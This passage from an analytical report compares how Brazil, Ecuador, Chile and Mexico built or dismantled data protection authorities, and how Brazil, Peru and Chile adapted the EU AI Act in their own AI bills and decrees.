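The country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though the law need not be identical. To decide this, the Commission must analyse the country's whole legal order, including the limits on its government's access to the data, as the European Commission (2026) set out in its decision on Brazil. The GDPR also requires it to consider whether the country has an independent authority that functions effectively, so passing a good law is not enough.

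The European Commission's test for adequacy was looser under the 1995 directive. Argentina's Congress had written an autonomous supervisory body into its 2000 data protection law, but the president vetoed the clauses on autonomy, and the body became an office of the Ministry of Justice. The Commission still recognised Argentina as adequate in 2003. It recognised Uruguay in 2012, four years after Uruguay passed its law. The Commission reviewed both decisions under the GDPR and kept them in January 2024.

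The other seven countries in the first wave have never had an adequacy decision. Some of their legislators may have hoped for one, but that hope cannot have been the only reason to copy European law, and not getting a decision did not lead those countries to repeal the laws they had copied.

Brazil waited longer than Argentina or Uruguay for an EU adequacy decision. The Commission published a draft in September 2025, the EDPB gave a generally favourable opinion in November, and the Commission adopted the final decision on 26 January 2026, 89 months after Brazil passed the LGPD. According to MediaLaws, the final text had more detail than the draft on government access to data and on high-risk processing, but it added nothing of substance on trade secrets. The Commission also gave weight to Brazilian law that draws little on the GDPR, including habeas data and the statute on access to public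 information.

The ANPD adopted a matching decision on the EU, so data now moves freely in both directions across an area of about 670 million consumers. *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026) notes that the EU's decision does not cover transfers made exclusively for public security and law enforcement. The two sides will hold a first review within four years, and either can suspend or repeal its decision if the other's protection declines. This gives Brazilian companies that rely on European data a reason to defend the ANPD against cuts or political interference.

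Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data* lists the ANPD's independence and enforcement powers among the things the Commission assessed. Both had changed a good deal since 2018. The ANPD began as an office within the presidency, and Congress gave it legal autonomy only in October 2022. The prospect of an adequacy decision probably helped those arguing for autonomy, although Brazil also wanted to join the OECD, which had made a similar recommendation.

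Other governments are now offering similar arrangements. In November 2026 the UK announced talks with the ANPD on data transfers, in DCMS's *UK-Brazil international data transfers arrangements* (2026). (DCMS is the British department for digital policy, culture, media and sport.)

### How long the institutions took

Three dates are enough to measure the lag between a law and its enforcement: when the state published the law, when the authority's leaders took office, and when the authority first punished someone. The second date matters more than the date the authority was legally created, because an authority can legally exist with nobody in it.

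| | Brazil | Ecuador | Chile (2024 law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law published | August 2018 | May 2021 | December 2024 |
| Authority at work | November 2020 | April 2024 | None by late November 2026 |
| First sanction | July 2023 | Late 2025 | None |
| Law to authority | 27 months | 35 months | More than 23 months so far |
| Authority to first sanction | 32 months | About 19 months | |
| Law to first sanction | 59 months | About 54 months | |

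Brazil's delay in setting up its data protection authority, the ANPD, began on the day the LGPD became law. President Michel Temer vetoed the part that created the authority because, he said, only the president may propose a new federal agency. He then created the ANPD by provisional measure in December 2018, but the next government did not fill its board until November 2020, about seven weeks after the LGPD took effect.

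Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, could not fine anybody until February 2023. The sanctions in the country's data protection law, the LGPD, applied only from August 2021, and the ANPD first had to write an inspection procedure and a method for calculating fines. Its first sanction, in July 2023, was a warning and fines of R$14,400 (about US$3,000) against Telekall Infoservice, a tiny telemarketing company that had offered lists of voters' WhatsApp contacts for a local election campaign. Almost five years after the law passed, the ANPD had not yet fined any company with the resources to contest a fine, though it makes sense for a new authority to start with a small and clear case.

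Ecuador's data protection sanctions took effect in May 2023, two years after the law, but nobody could impose them until the country's first data protection superintendent took office about 11 months later. The superintendency appears to have issued its first fines in late 2025, against football organisations. Ecuador went from having a working authority to issuing a first sanction faster than Brazil did, possibly because it could learn from authorities elsewhere.

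The measurements are rough and come from very few countries. A first sanction is also a poor measure of an authority's work, since guidance and warnings can change behaviour without a fine. Courts can protect people too. In May 2020, before the LGPD was in force and before the ANPD had any directors, Brazil's Supreme Court relied on the constitution to suspend an order requiring telephone companies to give their customers' data to the national statistics institute. Existing courts could therefore stop a government measure quickly, but only after someone brought a case.

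### Chile postpones its law

Chile's Law 21.719 was supposed to avoid Brazil's problem by having the new data protection agency operating by 1 June 2026, six months before companies' duties would begin on 1 December. Marusic (2026), in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales*, reported in August that the agency was still not in place and that associations of large companies wanted a postponement. The associations argued that companies would otherwise have to comply without knowing how the agency would interpret the law.

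In early August two ministers were already weighing whether to delay the whole law or change only the agency, according to La República's *Chile evalúa postergar la entrada en vigencia de la Ley de Protección* (2026). The government's bill did both. It moved the start to December 2027 and enlarged the agency's board from three members to five, but left the law's duties unchanged. The official reasons were to give companies and public bodies more time to adapt and the agency more time to issue its rules, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026).

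In late October, the Senate voted 33 to 6 to shorten the proposed one-year delay, setting the law's start at 15 October 2027, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026). The lower house approved the delay in mid-November, which left the bill ready to become law. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports that the board members will be appointed early so that they can settle how to apply the law before it takes effect. Congress had debated the original law for more than seven years, but it approved the postponement about four weeks after the bill's first committee vote.

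The new board is better protected against political capture than a board whose members all leave together. Each member will serve a single six-year term, and two-thirds of sitting senators must approve each appointment. The first five will serve staggered terms (two for six years, two for four and one for two), so that no president can easily replace everyone at once. However, the two-thirds rule also allows a minority of senators to block an appointment and leave a seat empty.

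There was a reasonable case for the delay. Without an agency, a company has nobody to ask whether it has read a vague clause correctly, and a careful company may spend money on compliance that the agency later finds unnecessary. Kenneth Daniels, who heads the security company Widefense, told 24 Horas in *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) that the law demands a disproportionate effort from small companies. But Congress postponed both the duties and the penalties, when it could have postponed only the fines. Felipe Harboe, a former senator, had proposed to the Senate committee that the law apply in stages and that the substantive rules stay in force. Brazil took a similar approach, and people there could rely on their new rights in court almost a year before the ANPD could fine anyone.

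Postponing the law after the state missed its own deadline gave the companies it was going to regulate another ten and a half months. It also created a bad incentive. If a late agency is enough to postpone a law, the law's opponents have a reason to keep the agency late, for instance by lobbying against its budget. *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), an opinion column in El Mostrador, argues that the extra time makes sense only if the government uses it to appoint the board, set up the agency and publish the guidance that the law requires. Even if all of that happens on time, Chile will have taken 34 months from publishing the law to having it in force with an authority to enforce it.

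The European Union had postponed its high-risk AI rules a few months earlier, partly because national authorities were late, so Chile's delay is little evidence of unusual incompetence. But Chile's AI bill would make the same data protection agency responsible for supervising AI, so each month of delay in setting up the agency also delays when Chile could supervise AI under its own law.

### Mexico abolishes its authority

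Mexico had one of the region's most established data protection authorities, the National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI). It grew out of a body founded in 2002 to handle freedom of information requests. It took on data protection in 2010, and a constitutional reform made it autonomous from the government in 2014.

Even before Congress abolished INAI, Mexico's data protection authority, the government was able to weaken it without changing the data protection law. INAI needed at least five of its seven commissioners to hold a meeting, but by April 2023 only four remained because the president had vetoed two appointments and the Senate had not filled the vacancies. The institute could not decide cases for several months, until the Supreme Court allowed it to sit with four members.

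In December 2024 Mexico amended its constitution to abolish INAI and several other autonomous bodies. The government argued that they were expensive and duplicated the work of ministries. New laws in March 2025 moved INAI's data protection functions to the Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Government, whose head the president appoints. Mexico also replaced its 2010 data protection law, but the new law kept most of the same rights for individuals and duties for companies.

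Mexico's transfer of data protection complaints from INAI to a ministry matters most for complaints against the state. Ministries, the tax service and public hospitals hold a large share of Mexicans' personal data, and a member of the president's cabinet now decides whether they have misused it. The transfer may do less harm to complaints against private companies, which a ministry with enough staff could in principle handle well, so it would be worth comparing the ministry's caseload with INAI's after a few years.

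Mexico's international commitments did not prevent the abolition of INAI. Three countries in the region, Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, have joined the Council of Europe's Convention 108 on data protection, and Mexico also accepted an additional protocol that requires supervisory authorities to act with complete independence. Breaking that commitment carried no immediate penalty. Mexico had no EU adequacy decision to lose, whereas a Brazilian government that abolished the ANPD would put free data flows with the EU at risk. One case cannot prove that an adequacy decision would have saved INAI, but such a decision would at least have given the institute's defenders a concrete consequence to point to.

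### What the precedent predicts for AI

The data protection record supports a few predictions about AI law that later events could prove wrong.

AI laws, like the data protection laws, will probably pass well before the agencies that enforce them are working. If Brazil passed an AI law in January 2027 and repeated its data protection timetable, it would have a working regulator in the spring of 2029 and issue its first sanction at the end of 2031. It will probably move faster, because the ANPD already exists and would coordinate AI supervision under the bill now in the Chamber of Deputies. If Brazil still took about five years to punish anyone under the new law, that would suggest that the lack of an agency delayed data protection enforcement less than the time needed to write procedures, hire people and build cases. Countries that create a new body for AI will probably be slower than Brazil,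 and Chile could be slower still because it has to set up its data protection agency first.

A country can also lose regulatory independence after achieving it. Constitutional status and more than a decade of experience did not protect Mexico's INAI. Legislators drafting AI bills tend to focus on creating an authority, but rules on vacancies and budgets may matter as much. A clause letting the board work with empty seats, or keeping members in office until their successors arrived, would have prevented INAI's months of paralysis in 2023.

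Outside rewards seem to help, but the AI Act offers governments nothing like adequacy, so Brazil gets cooperation from the EU on AI instead. The European Commission's *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath and Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior* (2026) describes the data decisions as a basis for working more closely together on the global debate about AI. In June 2026 the two sides signed a digital partnership that includes AI and data governance, according to ABC Color's *Brasil y UE firman alianza digital* (2026). This cooperation can train officials, but it gives exporters nothing valuable that they would lose if a president dissolved the regulator. If rewards matter as much as Brazil's and Mexico's experience suggests, AI authorities in the region should turn out weaker than data protection authorities in countries with an adequacy decision.

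A data protection authority can act on AI before any AI law exists. Italy's authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 over unlawful data collection and the lack of age checks, more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act. In July 2024, Brazil's authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI.

Under Article 20 of Brazil's LGPD, a person can ask for a review of a decision that a machine made alone, for example on credit, and for an explanation of the criteria and procedures behind it. The company may refuse to explain on grounds of commercial secrecy, but the regulator, the ANPD, may then audit the automated processing for discrimination. Chile's Law 21.719 also includes rights concerning automated decisions, but Chileans must now wait until October 2027 to use them.

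The comparison with AI oversight is seriously limited because data protection law mainly regulates how an organisation handles information. An inspector can often settle a case from documents that show whether a company had a legal basis for collecting data, whom it shared them with and how long it kept them. Lawyers can do much of this work, with some help from security specialists. AI oversight needs the same legal work, but it also requires testing how a system behaves. A hospital could collect patients' records lawfully, store them safely and still use them in a triage model that underrates chest pain in women. Its paperwork might show nothing wrong, so somebody would have to test the model.

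Some AI risks involve no personal data. If a model helps an attacker find a flaw in a power company's software, data protection law gives the authority almost no basis to act.

For these reasons, the 27 months Brazil took to get an authority working, and the 35 months Ecuador took, are better read as a minimum for any country that starts from nothing and wants to test AI systems as well as read documents about them. A country that already has a working data protection authority can be ready for the legal work sooner, and much of the region's early AI oversight will probably be legal work.

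## How Brazil, Peru and Chile rewrote the EU AI Act

Peru has an AI law and a detailed decree in force. Brazil has a general AI bill that only its Senate has passed, and Chile has a bill in its Senate that the government now wants to replace. Drafters in all three countries drew on the EU AI Act, but they dropped some duties, assigned others to different parties and added rights. Each change affects what a regulator would need to apply the text. For example, a right to human review means the regulator has to handle complaints, and making impact assessments optional can leave it without documents to check.

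### The provisions side by side

The table compares the EU Act with the text that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024, Peru's law and decree, and the European-style bill that Chile's previous government introduced in 2024. It leaves out the very different proposal that Chile's current government filed in December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | Brazil (Senate text) | Peru (law and decree) | Chile (2024 bill) |
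|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Four | Excessive (banned), high, and everything else | Improper (banned), high, acceptable | Unacceptable (banned), high, limited, no evident risk |
| Banned uses | Nine practices, including social scoring, scraping faces, and emotion recognition at work and school | Seven, including harmful manipulation, social scoring by the state, predicting individuals' crimes, and autonomous weapons | Include manipulation, autonomous lethal capability, mass surveillance without a legal basis, and live biometric identification | Include social scoring, harmful manipulation, and live biometric identification |
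| Who is bound | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors | Developers, distributors and deployers | Everyone, with heavier duties for public bodies | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors |
| Rights of affected people | Explanation of some high-risk decisions; complaint to an authority | Information, privacy and non-discrimination for all AI; explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk AI | Principles such as human oversight and transparency | Principles; compensation under the Civil Code |
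| General-purpose models | Separate duties, heavier above a compute threshold | Separate duties, heavier for systemic risk | No definition | Classified by use |
| Sanctions | Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover | Fines of up to 2% of turnover in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement | Existing authorities apply their own laws | Fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units (about US$1.4 million) |
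| Timetable | In stages from 2025 to 2030 | Most rules two years after publication; bans, general-purpose AI and copyright after 180 days | In force since January 2026, with duties phased over one to four years | Not passed |

Chile's bill stayed closest to the European structure. Brazil's senators dropped the European tier for systems, such as chatbots, that have only transparency duties. A separate tier would have added little, because their bill gives people the right to know that they are dealing with an automated system, whatever its risk. According to *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026), a report on a webinar about Peru and Chile, Peru's three risk levels are a simplified variant of the European ones.

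The high-risk lists in Brazil and the EU overlap heavily. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), Brazil's covers hiring and dismissal, student selection, welfare benefits, courts, border control and critical infrastructure. Zanatta and Rielli work at Data Privacy Brasil, a nonprofit that helped draft the original bill and campaigned for it. Brazil's list also names medical diagnosis and driverless vehicles, which the EU covers mostly through its product safety laws. Credit scoring is on the EU's list but not Brazil's, so a lender's system would probably count as high-risk in Brazil only if an authority treated credit as an essential service.

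#### The bans

Brazil's senators left out the EU's bans on scraping images to build face databases and on recognising emotions at work and school. Their text classes emotion recognition as high-risk instead. They also limited the ban on social scoring to public authorities, whereas the EU's ban covers companies too. But the Brazilian bans go further in covering autonomous weapons, which the EU Act excludes along with other military uses, and AI that enables the production of child sexual abuse material. The EU banned such AI only in 2026.

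Two of the Brazilian bans would be hard to apply as written. One forbids systems that assess a person's traits or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit a crime. But the list of high-risk systems, which are allowed under conditions, includes those that administrative authorities use to predict offences by profiling individuals. The difference may depend on which authority uses the system or on whether the offence is criminal, and a court would probably have to decide which.

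The other rule bans live biometric identification in public spaces, such as cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a database. Police may still use it in four situations, including to carry out arrest warrants and to recapture escaped defendants. Brazilian police already commonly use face recognition to search crowds for people with outstanding warrants, so the ban would leave much current practice in place. Throughout 2024, Data Privacy Brasil opposed allowing the technology.

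Peru's decree starts from a general test instead of a closed list. It defines improper use, as quoted by the law firm PRCP (2025), as any use that affects fundamental rights or well-being in an irreversible, significant and negative way. Other harmful uses are high-risk if they endanger life, dignity, freedom or safety. A general test can cover unforeseen uses, but this one is hard to meet. An authority that wanted to stop a system under it might have to show that the harm was irreversible, which is difficult for, say, a wrongly refused loan.

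Osterling's *Nuevo marco legal para la IA en el Perú* (2025) also lists the decree's specific bans. A company or agency may not use AI to manipulate people's decisions, give it autonomous lethal capability, or use it to infer sensitive data for discriminatory purposes. The decree also bans mass surveillance that has no legal basis, and live biometric identification in public except in exceptional cases. The surveillance ban adds little where another law already authorises the surveillance. Gianfranco Mejía, a Peruvian law lecturer who spoke at the webinar, warned that many of the bans depend on conditions of this kind, so their scope will become clear only through individual cases.

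#### Individual rights

The EU Act mainly sets out what companies must do before they sell a product. It gives affected people the right to complain to an authority and to get an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, but leaves most other individual rights to the GDPR. Brazil's bill gives people more rights and states them earlier. Anyone who deals with an AI system has a right to information, privacy and non-discrimination. When a high-risk system makes or shapes a decision, they can also ask for an explanation, challenge the decision and have a human review it. The explanation must be free and in simple language.

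PL 2338/2023 would restore, for high-risk systems, the right to human review that Brazil removed from its data protection law. A job applicant whose CV was rejected by software could ask for a person to review the decision. She can already request a review, but another machine may carry it out.

However, companies could limit the explanation to protect trade secrets, and all three high-risk rights depend on the "state of the art in technological development". A company could argue that it has done enough because nobody can yet explain the output of a large neural network. That argument is stronger for a language model than for a simple scoring formula, so the right to an explanation may be weakest for the newest systems. The bill leaves deadlines and procedures to the regulator, which would have to decide how much a company can withhold.

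Peru and Chile included fewer individual rights and relied more on principles. A transparency principle can guide a judge, but a citizen who wants to know why a ministry refused her a benefit needs a procedure, a deadline and somebody to complain to.

#### General-purpose models

Brazil's bill defines general-purpose AI in nearly the same way as the EU Act, and separately defines generative AI as AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code. It also borrows the idea of systemic risk. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the bill defines this as the risk of significant harm to individual and social fundamental rights from general-purpose or generative systems. Developers would have to assess the expected risks of such systems, and developers of systems with systemic risk would also have to document their tests and the risks they could not remove.

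Brazil's bill has no compute threshold like the EU's, so the regulator would have to decide from a model's effects which developers have the heavier duties. This avoids a threshold that goes out of date, but it requires more of the regulator, because a developer can dispute a judgment about effects more easily than a measurement of compute.

Peru's decree does not define general-purpose AI, so it sets no separate duties for the companies that train such models. If a Peruvian bank builds an assistant on a US model, the decree can apply to the bank's use of it. The bank probably knows little about how the developer tested the model, and the decree does not require the developer to share that information. Chile's 2024 bill, which sorts systems by use, has a similar gap. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a study from the Catholic University of Chile, criticises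 the bill for ignoring the technical reality of foundation models, which other companies build into many different products.

### What Brazil's Senate added and took out

A committee of jurists appointed by the legislature spent a year drafting Brazil's bill, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in 2023. Much of the private sector had wanted a law made only of principles, and the Chamber of Deputies passed a short bill of that kind in 2021. The jurists chose a risk-based law instead because they thought a federal statute with no specific rules for dangerous uses would achieve little.

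Most of the bargaining took place in the last weeks before the Senate voted. On 28 November 2024 the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, published a version that softened the duties for high-risk uses. At the request of the National Confederation of Industry, he removed worker protections, including provisions on mass layoffs and workers' participation in impact assessments. Senator Marcos Rogério then proposed amendments to remove the copyright provisions and the remaining provisions on work, but Gomes rejected both. The committee approved the text on 5 December, and the Senate passed it five days later.

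Earlier drafts had put the algorithms that social media platforms use to recommend and spread content to large audiences on the high-risk list. Opposition senators objected, and the committee removed the algorithms from the list in the final days. Platforms would otherwise have had to carry out impact assessments of their recommendation systems and document how those systems worked.

This change brought Brazil closer to the AI Act, which does not list these algorithms either. But the EU regulates them through the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommendation systems. Brazil had no equivalent law when its senators voted, which shows how a country that copies one European law can miss protections that Europeans get from another.

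The largest addition concerns copyright. The Brazilian bill requires developers to disclose which protected works they used, lets authors refuse the use of their works, and entitles them to payment when a company uses the works in commercial AI systems. Research organisations, museums, libraries and schools may mine texts and data without permission if they have no commercial purpose. The AI Act does not require developers to pay authors. Authors in the EU can reserve their works against commercial data mining under a separate directive, and any payment then depends on private deals.

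Musicians, actors and writers campaigned hard for these clauses. Marisa Monte led a call for clear rules, and Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso, Milton Nascimento and Fernanda Torres signed a letter to the senators. The clauses brought the bill famous supporters who would otherwise have had little interest in its conformity assessments, but they also gave technology companies a financial reason to oppose it. Payment depends on knowing which works a developer used, and a regulator would struggle to check a foreign company's disclosure without seeing the training data.

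Chile's previous government proposed an exception that would let AI developers use protected works without permission. A legislative committee first narrowed it to non-commercial research and then unanimously rejected it, according to a statement by SCD, the Chilean musicians' rights society, in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *SCD sobre el nuevo artículo que modifica la ley de propiedad intelectual* (2026). By May 2026, SCD was opposing a new article that would allow the same use.

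Zanatta and Rielli welcomed the Senate's text as protective of fundamental rights, despite the concessions. Their organisation had spent years on the bill, so they had reasons to see it as a success. Still, the text kept the bill's core of bans, a high-risk list, impact assessments and individual rights. The regulator also kept the power to add new high-risk uses, despite pressure to weaken that power.

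### Why Brazil's Chamber has not voted

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, ran into a constitutional problem because a senator introduced it. Only the president may propose laws that create federal administrative bodies, and courts have often applied this rule to laws that give such bodies new duties. The bill would create a national system of AI regulators and make the ANPD, the data protection authority, its coordinator. President Temer vetoed the creation of the ANPD in 2018 on the same grounds.

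The president's signature would not solve the problem, because Brazil's Supreme Court has held that it does not validate a bill introduced by the wrong branch of government. A company facing a fine could therefore argue that the authority had no valid power to impose it. If the courts agreed, they might strike down the law's enforcement provisions but leave its duties in place.

The government responded in December 2025 with a complementary bill that would create the system and formally name the ANPD as coordinator, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). This is a sound legal remedy, but Congress now has to approve the institutions as well as the rules, and opponents of either can delay both.

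The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, and the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had agreed that Ribeiro would publish his opinion on 19 May 2026 and the full Chamber would vote on 27 May, but neither happened. TozziniFreire, a law firm, attributes the repeated postponements to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the electoral calendar. Brazil held general elections in October, and deputies running for re-election had little to gain from a vote that would anger either artists or industry. On 21 August the bill was still waiting for Ribeiro's opinion and had no voting date, and no vote took place before the elections.

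The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. The Chamber's rules shelve many unfinished bills at that point, but not those from the Senate, so PL 2338/2023 can continue. But the special committee considering it would lapse, and the newly elected deputies would have to set up another, perhaps with a different rapporteur. If they amended the text, it would go back to the Senate. Brazil's first general AI law is therefore unlikely to take effect soon, and most of its rules would apply only two years after publication.

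Some regulators wrote their own rules while Congress was still negotiating the general law. In February 2026, the Federal Council of Medicine, a professional body, used its existing mandate to adopt a binding resolution that leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the doctor and forbids AI systems from giving a diagnosis directly to a patient. The resolution has applied since 26 August.

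### Peru's short law and long decree

In July 2023, Peru passed Law 31814, Latin America's first law specifically on AI. The law is short and mostly declares principles. It aims to promote the use of AI for economic and social development, and it puts no concrete duties on companies. It defines AI differently from the OECD, whose definition Mejía considers better.

Nearly all the concrete rules are in the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo N° 115-2025-PCM* (2025), a 36-article decree published on 9 September 2025. A May 2024 draft covered only the public sector. A November 2024 draft covered both sectors, and in Mejía's view its requirements for private companies went beyond what a law meant to promote AI could support. The final version also covers both sectors but places more requirements on the state.

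The difference is clearest in impact assessments. A public body that uses a high-risk system must analyse its impact, but this is optional for a private company. If a public hospital and a private clinic in Lima buy the same triage tool, only the hospital has to study how it could harm patients. For private companies, the decree's references to technical standards are also closer to encouragement than obligation.

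There is a case for starting with public bodies, because they decide on benefits, policing and court cases, and citizens can't choose another supplier. A government can also give orders to its own ministries more easily than to a foreign company. But banks, clinics and employers affect people's lives too, and the Peruvian rules leave the most useful document for an inspector optional for their high-risk systems.

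The decree came into force on 22 January 2026, but its duties begin in stages. Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) sets out separate timetables for the public and private sectors. The earliest date seems to apply to the main branches of the state and to private users in health, education, justice, security and finance. Gutiérrez and Hurtado put that date in September 2026 and the last one in September 2030, although four years from publication would end in September 2029. Either way, many private users have several more years before the duties apply to them.

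The decree may also face a challenge in court. Peru's constitution lets the president issue regulations for a law, but not contradict or distort it, and it protects people from having to do what no law requires. Law 31814 promotes AI and contains no bans, while the decree prohibits some uses and imposes duties. Mejía expects companies to raise this as a defence once authorities apply the rules to them. Lawyers have only recently begun to debate the point, and no court has to rule on it until somebody brings a case. Congress could remove the doubt by passing the bans and main duties as a statute.

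Enforcement is also scattered. The digital government office that leads AI policy can check public bodies but cannot inspect or punish private companies, so that falls to the consumer, data protection and sector authorities under their own laws. This division and the doubtful legal basis make the private-sector part of the decree look weak. Peru finished first largely by passing a law that required very little, then putting the contested decisions in the decree, which ranks below a law.

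Narrower rules have been simpler to apply. In April 2025 Peru amended its criminal code to make the use of AI an aggravating factor in several crimes. The change is in force, and police and prosecutors can apply it without a new agency or a technical standard. By July 2026 Peru had nine laws centred on AI, more than any other country in the region, and its Congress was considering nearly fifty more bills.

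### Chile's European-style bill

Chile prepared for longer than Peru did. It published a national AI policy in 2021 and updated it in 2024. It was the first country to apply UNESCO's method for assessing AI readiness, in a process with more than 300 participants (Diario Constitucional, 2024). The 2021 policy concentrated on foundations such as data protection and cybersecurity and did not propose a general AI law.

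Members of Chile's Congress introduced an AI bill in April 2023. Danielle Zaror, a law scholar at the University of Chile who spoke at the same webinar as Mejía, considers it technically weak. President Gabriel Boric's government responded in May 2024 with its own bill, which took much of its structure from the AI Act, and Congress merged the two. The government's bill, sponsored by eleven ministries, had 32 permanent articles, of which 18 remained when the Chamber of Deputies sent the text to the Senate. Among other things, the deputies had removed a technical council on AI.

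Amunátegui and colleagues use Chile's bill to show the problems that borrowing from the EU can cause. Some of the bill's terms came from the EU but matched nothing in Chilean law. It defined emotion recognition systems but never mentioned them again, and it had more definitions about biometrics than it needed. It also gave the data protection agency broad new duties without a clear increase in its budget. The drafting problems are easy to correct, but the agency's new duties are a more serious problem because it is not yet operating.

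They also object to a general AI law, which they compare to a framework law for electricity or mathematics. A chatbot raises questions of consumer law in a shop and medical liability in an operating theatre, so they would amend the laws of each sector and let specialised regulators supervise AI there. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a risk-based law also classifies systems by use and would treat the two chatbots differently. Their argument about overlap is stronger, because banks and hospitals already have regulators and adding a general AI law creates disputes about who is in charge.

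Zaror raised a related problem with liability. The bill applies the ordinary rules of the Civil Code to claims for damage, but Chile has special rules for harm by the state and for traffic accidents, where the law holds some people liable without proof of fault. A victim of a driverless car could be worse off under the bill than under the existing traffic rules.

By July 2026 Zaror thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its existing form. President José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in March, didn't support it, and the new senators showed little enthusiasm either. Yet in early November the Senate's science committee approved it unanimously, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026). The vote is weaker evidence of support for the European model than it appears. The committee had been waiting for a replacement text promised by the government, and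 when none arrived, the senators approved the idea of legislating and gave everybody until 4 December to propose amendments.

### Chile's change of model

The government filed its replacement on the day of the deadline. The new text is a framework law that lets people develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation (Olmos and Rivera, 2026, *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, Diario Financiero). It concentrates on the state's role and leaves sanctions to sector and general laws. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, said it enshrines the freedom to innovate.

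Lincolao had been explaining the change since August. She called the previous government's bill "incongruente" (inconsistent) and objected that it followed a European approach centred on preventing risks and prohibiting uses, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). She pointed instead to the United States and Singapore, which in her view encourage investment and innovation. In September, while her ministry was still drafting, she took a delegation to Washington to visit the White House and NASA (Corvalán, *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca*, 2026).

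She gave two further reasons in October. In Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), she argued that Chile should be able to develop, test and experiment with AI at every level, because a country that only observes is a passenger. She wanted a flexible law without risk categories. She also told Gómez (2026), in *Ximena Lincolao*, that the debate could not have a fearful tone because fear paralyses, and that the choice between innovation and safety was a false dilemma. She accepted that AI would increase unemployment and proposed training in response.

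Her case has some force for local companies, since Chile's AI industry is small and compliance costs weigh most on small firms. But the phrase "without prior authorisation" overstates the difference from Europe, because most providers of high-risk systems in the EU assess their own systems. Chile would lose the list of duties for high-risk uses, and a penalty for breaching them, if it abandoned the European model.

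The comparison with Singapore and the United States also leaves out a good deal. Singapore has no general AI law, as Amunátegui and colleagues note, but it does have financial and data protection rules that touch on AI, a government framework for testing AI systems, and guidance on generative AI. Both countries can manage with fewer AI rules partly because other institutions handle some of the oversight.

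How well Chile's proposal works will therefore depend on the laws to which it delegates. The record is mixed:

- Since 2022 labour inspectors have had the power to examine the algorithms of delivery and ride-hailing platforms after a complaint. Zaror said in July 2026 that she knew of no inspection of this kind.
- Also in 2022, the consumer agency instructed companies to tell customers when a chatbot was answering them and when prices were dynamic. Zaror found that companies largely complied, despite initial resistance.
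- The new data protection law, one of the most obvious tools against misuse of AI, will not apply until October 2027.

The consumer agency's success suggests that an existing regulator with a simple instruction can change behaviour. Examining an algorithm is harder than checking for a notice, and the labour inspectors' record suggests that giving regulators a legal power doesn't give them the skill to use it.

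Chilean experts had warned about the change before the government filed its text. Experts consulted in September for *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) said the challenge would be to reduce bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. In *Ley de IA en Chile*, an opinion column in El Dínamo, Gandolfi (2026) warned that Chile risked regulating too late. He argued that the country needs a governance model that protects people and develops domestic AI capacity, and that people lose sight of this when they treat the debate as a contest between speeding the technology up and restraining it.

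Amunátegui and colleagues had already recommended dropping the risk categories and relying on sector laws, so the government could cite them in support. But they also wanted technical standards for building models and a requirement that every public body examine and register the AI it uses. Before spending money on a system, a ministry would need an audit report showing that the system had been tested, and anybody could ask to see the report. They warned against laws that proclaim goals without the procedures or money to achieve them. If the substitute's focus on the state includes duties like these, it could give Chile more real oversight than the 2024 bill. If it consists mainly of promises to promote AI, it will have the weakness they described.

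The government was divided over the draft. In early November, officials in the president's office, the ministry that manages the government's bills and the finance ministry raised technical, legal and fiscal objections, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). The finance ministry's objection concerned a tax break that would have let technology companies write off the full cost of their investments at once. Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works are now up for debate in Congress.

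The Senate has not yet accepted the substitute. Its committee can approve, change or reject it, and the Chamber of Deputies would then have to approve any version the Senate passes. The deputies passed the risk-based version before the last election, so the new Chamber would be voting on a very different law under the same bill number.

### Positions in six other countries

General AI laws are a small part of what legislators in the region produce. Gutiérrez and Hurtado report that a database at the University of the Andes in Colombia held 716 binding rules and proposals on AI from 23 countries and territories on 3 July 2026. Of these, 109 were general AI texts, and 268 dealt mainly with AI but covered a specific subject, such as a criminal offence. Legislatures or governments had approved 113 of the 716, and 423 were still pending. Narrow changes have generally moved faster than comprehensive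 ones.

The six countries below fall into three rough groups. In "adopting" countries, the main proposal follows the European risk-based pattern. "Adapting" countries are combining foreign ideas with their own rules. In "resisting" countries, the government prefers promoting AI or regulating it very lightly.

- Colombia (adopting): rapporteurs recommended a general, risk-based bill to Congress in December 2025, as Congreso de Colombia's *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate* (2025) records.
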